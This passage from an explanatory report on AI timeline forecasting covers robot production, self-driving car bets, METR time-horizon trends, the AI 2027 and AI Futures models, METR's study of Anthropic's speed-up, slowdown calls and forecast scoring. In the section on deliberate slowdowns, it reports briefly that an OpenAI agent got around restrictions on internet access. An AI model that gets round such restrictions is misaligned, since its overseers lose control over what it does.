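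That makes the profit motive important. Collier suggested that a chip factory that runs without people would be extremely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff saves their wages but may not make the factory run faster, and he assumed that most routine tasks there were already automated. Cotra replied that the larger gains would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but questioned whether physical labour was the constraint. Collier also pointed out that the incentive is much weaker further up the supply chain, and chip production depends on mines and logistics.

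The software trend matters most for whether automated AI researchers would solve robotics quickly. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI able to match human AI researchers would amount to millions of researchers instead of thousands. They would soon produce systems that learn new skills, including how to control robots, from orders of magnitude less data. The remaining work would mainly be deploying the AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee thinks that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but that matching a body that heals itself might require a new kind of technology and decades of development. Cotra replies that such systems might skip conventional robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines.

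Neither Cotra nor Lee can point to a precedent, because nobody has yet had millions of AI researchers, but they largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would expect later dates for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would expect earlier dates if the number of humanoid robots rose sharply, even if the robots weren't very good.

### How fast robot production could grow

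Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly factories could supply the robots if the robots became useful. The table shows its figures. The last column gives the yearly rate of production three years after an assumed sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
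| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million central estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | – |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

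Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid robot trend unreliable because it starts from tiny numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than useful work. Extending the trend would give about 75 million robots a year by 2031.

The first of two estimates of a production surge's effect used historical cases. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, a surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge for humanoid robots would imply production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

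The second way was to look for bottlenecks, which gave the lower figures in the table. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that slow a motor down to give a joint more force. The world makes about 3 million a year of one kind, and a humanoid needs six of them, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming no other industry buys any. Lee thinks robots need better hands. Robots with more dexterous hands, such as the ones Tesla is developing, could need three times as many reducers or more, so fewer could be built at first.

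Lee expects the move from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. As a rough check using the Epoch AI figures, if factories are making 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubles every year, the total passes 100 million around the end of 2033, six years after the surge began. If they are making 1.5 million a year and output doubles every two years, the total reaches 100 million in about 2040, 12 years after the surge began. Neither calculation includes robots wearing out, the problem that worries Lee most.

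The estimates also leave out robots that help build other robots and AI that manages the expansion better than people would, either of which could shorten the delay. They measure the delay from the point when robots can already do most manual work, and don't predict when that point will come.

Farms may be able to automate without waiting for humanoid robots. Sabanto's kit turns an existing tractor into a robot, which avoids most of these limits. But even if the number of farms using it doubled every year, growing from 50 to the roughly 300,000 that grow corn in the United States would take more than 12 years.

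### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the most complete test so far of forecasts about physical automation. Brooks collected some of the optimistic predictions. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis for 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee both doubted this, and it didn't happen.

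Such statements are not a fair sample of what people believed. The blog post *Self-driving car bets* disputes that there was wild overoptimism, and says that most experts and people in technology thought self-driving cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023. Its author thinks forecasters should use wide error bars when predicting seven years of technical progress, and says that some events could have gone differently, including the pandemic, which hurt ride-hailing.

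Timothy B. Lee made a more precise forecast in a $500 bet with the writer Ryan Avent, who had claimed in November 2010 that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) sets out the terms. Lee would lose if, on the daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it, either from inside or remotely.

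Lee gave several reasons for doubt. The cars of 2010 relied on a person to take over near pedestrians, and he expected them to fail in fog, rain and ice. A product would also have to survive careless users without the engineers who look after a prototype. The car would need backup systems because a crash, unlike a dropped phone call, can kill. Manufacturers would face large lawsuits even if their cars were safer than human drivers, and regulators would fear the blame for a death more than they valued the lives saved. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problems, but not both, because serious political debate would not start until prototypes had a good safety record.

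The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. He and Avent reviewed it on Lee and Ball's podcast, *AI Summer*, and concluded that he had been right for the wrong reasons. Regulation mattered less than he had expected, while logistics and a long series of rare situations did more to slow Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project.

The wording of the bet also mattered. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, a decade earlier than Lee expected consumers to have such cars. If the bet had been about a driverless ride within one city, Avent would have won. Waymo also employs remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, so even a trip to Philadelphia might have broken the rule against outside help. Pottinger's tractor would break that rule too, because it needs help at every field boundary.

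codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* describes an even stricter bet, which is still open. The programmer John Carmack wagers $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions will be commercially available in major cities by January 2030. Waymo could keep expanding for years without meeting those terms.

### Skills, production and the cost of failure

To estimate when AI could do physical work, a forecaster first needs a record of how robots' skills have improved. METR's doubling times differed widely between fields, so the software rate can't safely be assumed to apply to robots. For farming, a useful record would show how often each generation of robots can clear a blocked planter or replace a worn part without help, and how many hours the robots run between breakdowns. Cotra wants similar records for robot hands, and an account of which jobs in chip and power production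 people still do.

A forecast has to use the success rate that the job requires. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means a hundred times fewer failures. A time horizon measured at 50% or even 80% success gives almost no information about reliability at that level. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a curve on which the time horizon falls from nearly five hours at 50% success to less than ten seconds at 99%. The curve is too uncertain at 99% to take the ten-second figure literally, but it shows that a forecaster who treats a long horizon as a sign of reliability is assuming a great deal.

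How reliable a machine must be depends on how much harm a failure does. A coding agent that fails a test loses a few minutes and tries again. If Pottinger's tractor plants 100 acres in a 20-hour day and is checked every four hours, a fault can spoil about 20 acres before anyone notices, and he may not be able to replant in time. A self-driving car that fails can kill someone. This is why slow weeding robots can go on sale long before they are perfect, while self-driving cars needed many years of testing. Learning from failures is also slower in farming, because a corn field gives one harvest a year, while a coding agent can run thousands of tests in a day.

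Once a capable robot exists, production rates determine how long it takes to build enough of them to matter. Whether that time adds to the forecast depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Lee argued in 2010 that the obstacles to self-driving cars came one after another, so the delays added up. Cotra's ten-year forecast relies on companies automating physical work and software in parallel, with factories, training data and robots all improving before AI research is fully automated. Rising output of robots that still can't do much useful work would be early evidence for her view if buyers begin to use them for more than research and marketing.

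## Whether the trend will speed up or slow down

The further away a milestone is, the more its forecast date depends on how long the later doublings take. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026 and gives the dates by which AI would succeed half the time on projects the size of Steve Newman's Writely and Scalyr.

| Assumed pace | Writely (2,000 hours) | Scalyr (200,000 hours) |
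|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% more than the last | October 2028 | May 2033 |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | December 2029 | November 2033 |

The first three rows begin with the same doubling time. Their dates for Writely fall within ten months of each other, but their dates for Scalyr are four and a half years apart. Current data can't show which row is right, so forecasters have to choose mostly by argument. In the first row the second doubling takes 11 days less than the first, and in the third row it takes 11 days more. Both differences are smaller than the 20 days by which METR's estimate of the recent doubling time moved in January 2026, when METR changed the tasks but the models stayed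 the same.

### The feedback argument

The main argument for faster progress is that AI can do part of the research that improves AI. A better model helps its developers build the next one sooner, and that one helps them even more, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating AI research produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

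When AI is used to improve AI, progress speeds up only if the amount of research that can be done grows faster than the amount each new improvement needs. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If the next doubling needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, it will take 1.8 ÷ 2, or 90%, of the time. If it needs three times as much, because researchers have already found the easy ideas, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down even though AI does all the research.

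While people still do much of the work, AI agents speed up AI progress by less than the gains in individual productivity suggest. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) thought that agents might soon make many AI researchers 50% more productive. But experiments also need computing power, which agents don't provide, so they expected algorithms to improve only about 15% faster. They attributed half of all AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be about 7.5% faster.

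Time horizons could also grow faster without AI doing research, if each doubling of task length requires a smaller improvement in the model. In a common version of this argument, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Newman's objection to treating long projects as bundles of short ones applies here too, because he thinks larger projects require skills that smaller ones don't teach.

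### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic built both arguments into their forecast of a superhuman coder. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its faster recent ones. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would shorten, 45% that they would stay the same and 10% that they would lengthen. Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. They assumed that if doubling times shortened, each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

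On this curve, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time. Call the first doubling time D. The total time for all the doublings is

S = D + 0.9D + 0.81D + 0.729D + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term:

0.9S = 0.9D + 0.81D + 0.729D + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.1S = D, so S = 10D. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028.

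Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, the horizon would have to double 16.3 times from 15 minutes to reach that length. This would take until April 2031 if every doubling took 4.5 months, but only until April 2028 if each was 10% shorter than the last. Jurkovic's requirement was a month and a half, which takes about ten doublings and moves these dates to December 2028 and August 2027. The full model added time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted time because AI would help researchers along the way. Its median was 2027 for both forecasters.

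A computational physicist who went through the model's code objected most strongly to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, the date on which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the present horizon or the required one. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, it would have reached Lifland's ten years only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the same change would have added more than 13 years.

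The critic also pointed out that many curves grow faster than an exponential, and that Lifland and Jurkovic had given no good reason for choosing theirs. In every simulation, they assumed that each doubling of task length would take exactly 10% less time than the last, although few numbers affected the result more. At that rate, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks would take a little over 60% as long as going from one day to two. The critic doubted this, because an AI has far fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from than of short ones. Even the cases labelled "exponential" bent upwards once the model added the speed-up from AI research, so little of the forecast rested on simply extending METR's trend.

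The modellers conceded several errors and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found it more plausible than the critic's alternative. They argued that leaving out an important effect for lack of data would also be a mistake. Their best argument is that an AI that can do 100 years of work probably has little left to learn before it can do 1,000. They admitted that this is less clear for tasks of days or weeks, which are still far longer than the 15-minute tasks from which their forecast started. If each doubling of task length did not take less time than the last, they said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

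Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback. The median for the time-horizon version moved from 2027 to 2029, and the upper end of its 80% interval from 2039 to 2052.

### The AI Futures Model and its predecessors

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* still starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon an automated coder needs. The trend can then slow, because chip production, investment, hiring and energy supply may not keep growing at the present rate, or speed up, because AI helps with research or because longer tasks bring fewer new difficulties. Users can switch to constant or lengthening doubling times on the project's website.

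With the modellers' median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Better modelling contributed more to the change than new evidence about AI.

The modellers defend faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point the time horizon has no finite value. If they are right, the trend must steepen at some point, but their argument doesn't show when. The forecast date is much later if the trend stays exponential until the horizon reaches ten years than if it steepens today.

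The new model also separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Automated coders can set up experiments faster, but the company has limited computing power to run them, so faster progress depends increasingly on choosing better experiments. Growth in the model is fastest when research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Lifland put the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three.

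In two earlier models, Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, AI begins to speed up AI research before it can do all of it. Both models divide that research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The amount of research done in a year depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments. Research makes software more efficient, but both models assume that each further gain takes more effort than the last. More efficient software raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. With GATE's median inputs, general AI arrives in 2034. Both models base the compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Model replaced those comparisons with METR's trend.

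### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct attempt to measure the speed-up from AI research, the size of which was a guess for years. According to Infobae, METR's researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, compute used for training, past gains in efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

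The 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes only from Anthropic's index of test results. Drawing on the other evidence as well, METR judges overall that models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends a good deal on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, which left out the newest models, gave a speed-up of 1.7. Zvi says someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

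METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's training compute grew steadily both before and after October 2025, which can't explain why the pace of progress doubled. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it.

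The timing is some evidence that AI contributed to the speed-up, which Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours says began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for a year. Researchers also told METR that they were finding promising directions because Claude let them try many ideas easily. AI still works mostly as an assistant and can't make the most important contributions to training on its own.

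Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain in individual productivity may not speed up the company's progress by the same amount. Lifland and Jurkovic's reasoning from productivity to overall progress shows how much the two can differ.

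Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure, though it too requires many assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that researchers had therefore more than doubled their effective output, assuming each line is as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

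### Objections to the twofold figure

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the test scores but attributes part of the gain to Mythos's much larger training run, since such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly all gave a figure close to two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, but not METR's main evidence overall.

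METR says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with its competitors instead of with Anthropic's own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to undermine it, but was convinced by it.

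Anthropic's index contains mostly tasks that are easy to check, so the result may not extend to messier work. Todd's best guess is that this index gives more weight to programming and agents than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which depends more on difficult mathematics. He prefers Anthropic's index for detecting feedback because programming is more useful for AI research than difficult mathematics is.

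All this is hard to settle because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster. He promised that the company would do its own analysis.

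Anthropic has moved towards METR's view in its disclosures. In its August risk report, it said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, which only just supports that claim. Shortly before the study appeared, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on models it expects to build.

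How the pace changes next matters more to a forecaster than the size of the speed-up so far. If the pace rises once and then holds, a milestone that was 24 months away at the old pace is 13 months away at 1.9 times that pace, or 17 months away at Ord's figure of 1.4 times. AI 2027 has each doubling take less time than the last, which requires the pace to keep rising, and a year of data with one change of slope can't show that it will. METR thinks the acceleration may itself be increasing, but it has low confidence that there are no obstacles.

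### What spending explains

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano accept that AI progress has sped up but argue that each unit of progress has taken more research spending than the last. If a company triples its spending and doubles its pace, for instance, each unit of progress costs one and a half times as much, and the faster pace lasts only while spending keeps growing. Imas and Garicano also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

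Some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, made related points about METR's study. Hyperdimensional reports objections that the public evidence lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities. That growth in spending is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company also pays for the compute that runs experiments and AI agents. A company that uses its own AI for ten times as much work is both spending more and using AI to speed up research. Higher spending and AI-assisted research therefore overlap as explanations, and METR's 80% doesn't show how much of the acceleration would remain if the budget were fixed.

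In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam calculates that the feedback loop in which AI improvements lead to further improvements would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple loop of the strength he estimates, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 1% to 2%, then to progressively smaller gains, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%. Naam says that better data could change this conclusion. He supported it partly by arguing that progress showed no sign of speeding up, which METR's November study contradicts for Anthropic.

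Robin Hanson, another economist, lists more possible readings of METR's result in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, including a one-time jump, flaws in the benchmarks, developers optimising for the measured scores, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. The last gives a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

### Reinforcement learning and the growth of compute

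Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding correct answers and successful actions. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold, without buying more chips, by raising the share to 50%. It can do this only once, and afterward compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for this reason, and outlines a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. There is little sign of that so far, as METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is almost the same as the post's 3.5 months. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the comparison isn't exact.

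Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared. This is some evidence for a one-off change, because developers train those models largely by reinforcement learning, and a new method can raise the growth rate once without starting a loop in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

Total compute can't grow at its recent rate for long either, because training would become too expensive. Spending on training has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $240 billion in 2031 and $1.5 trillion in 2033. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model capped this spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. That is roughly $300 billion for the United States today, and spending would reach it in 2031 or 2032. Investors may stop much earlier if the returns disappoint them. Hanson doubts that revenue from customers can justify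 even the current level of spending.

Once spending levels off, compute grows by only 35% to 60% a year, as hardware gets cheaper. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows four- to fivefold a year instead of 13.5-fold. A 100,000-fold increase then takes seven to eight years instead of about four and a half. It would take even longer if algorithms also improved more slowly, which is likely when researchers can't run more experiments.

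AI companies could run short of chips and electricity before they run short of money. They already want more chips than TSMC can make, and new factories and power stations take years to build. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker project that slower growth in compute could delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by seven years if AI doesn't compensate with better algorithms. METR saw no evidence that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study. The limits therefore matter much more to a forecast for 2033 than to one for 2027.

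### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for decades

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, told Patel in a 2025 interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, that they expect general AI in 2045 or later. Besiroglu objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he compares to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power grew enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and the growth depended on all of these changes together.

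The comparison suggests that millions of automated researchers would soon have to wait for things they can't produce by thinking, such as chips, experiments or experience of other kinds of work. Their research would speed up progress for a while, then have less effect as these ran short. Lee makes a similar argument about robots, which need years of use before anyone knows how they wear out.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth. Their argument about timing is strongest for milestones that include the whole economy and weakest for coding, where an agent can write a program, test it and try again within minutes. They also gave their dates before Anthropic's speed-up. A forecaster could accept METR's finding and still agree with them about farming or chipmaking.

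### Deliberate slowdowns

AI companies could also slow down on purpose. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

Some companies had already paused part of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Even a complete pause delays a forecast only by its own length, and two weeks is short compared with a doubling time of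 3.6 months. These pauses were also partial, and METR still found Anthropic improving at about twice its old pace in October.

A lasting slowdown has a much larger effect. Halving the pace doubles the remaining wait, so a milestone due in two years would take four. Noahpinion considers even this a small gain, because it would only move an intelligence explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030. Halving Anthropic's pace would only undo its recent acceleration, returning it to roughly its pace in 2024 and 2025.

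Competition makes a longer slowdown difficult. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, reprints a statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. The signatories want industry and governments to have the option of gaining more time, but say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If only one company slows down, the date when the first company reaches a milestone may hardly change. Lifland and Jurkovic's dates assume no government or self-imposed slowdown, so someone who accepts their numbers but expects an industry-wide slowdown should forecast later dates.

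## How past forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. Moravec's date, Cotra's biological anchors and the bets on self-driving cars are single cases, but since 2022 larger groups have made numerical forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and other outcomes one to three years ahead. None of these forecasts extends to professional-level AI, but many rely on the same trends as forecasts that do.

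### Scoring a probability forecast

Researchers often score probability forecasts with the Brier score. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five events, and four of them happen. Those four contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the fifth contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Saying 100% each time would have scored 0.20. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

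A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in 2025. None did, so his squared error on that question was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 60% likely still fail to happen about 40% of the time.

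Even ten outcomes are few for judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, and the true chance of each is 60%, there is still about a one-in-six chance that at least eight happen and the forecaster looks well calibrated. AI forecasts are harder to judge because their outcomes are related. A new training method can raise scores on four benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it does badly on four forecasts because of one mistake.

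The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, graded its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, which makes the 48% hit rate harder to interpret, because the same rate would be impressive for surprising predictions but poor for safe ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest early test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded accuracy, and 38 questions had known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions covered AI, climate technology and weapons.

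Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
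| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have scored far better by answering 50% each time. The four results are related, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

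Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Correcting for the AI results by expecting all technology to arrive sooner would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

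Individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or another that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. This result supports forecasting from trends. However, many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits both algorithms. The result is weaker evidence for extending a fast-growing AI trend over many years.

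Accuracy on the 38 questions also did not show whose long-range views to trust, because the most and least accurate participants held similar views about the risks humanity faces by 2100. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### A survey about benchmarks in 2025

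Forecasts over a single year did better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. They were much more optimistic about AI progress than most researchers, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

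Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasters' predictions with the results. The last column shows how many of the 80% intervals contained the result.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
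| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On average, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the several hundred forecasts provide only five tests of the group's calibration. The share for OSWorld may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

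The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and 10% above it afterward.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much work a model with those scores can do. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore give little reason to prefer one group's date for professional-level AI.

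The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has again been too cautious. Its median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass six hours by December. METR has since changed its tasks, so the final figure won't be exactly comparable, but the new tasks would have to lower that figure by almost half for the panel's median to be right.

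### Revenue and other effects

AI Digest's forecasters did worse on questions about real-world effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times 12) was $16 billion, but it was actually $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the corrected figure gives $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so most forecasts would still have been far too low.

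The forecasters underestimated how much money AI companies would earn but overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Many respondents doubted that a model could help experts invent a truly new weapons threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they wrongly thought it unlikely that a model could reach the higher rating the other way, by giving real help to someone with only basic scientific training. These outcomes depend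 on OpenAI's judgement as well as on the models, and OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

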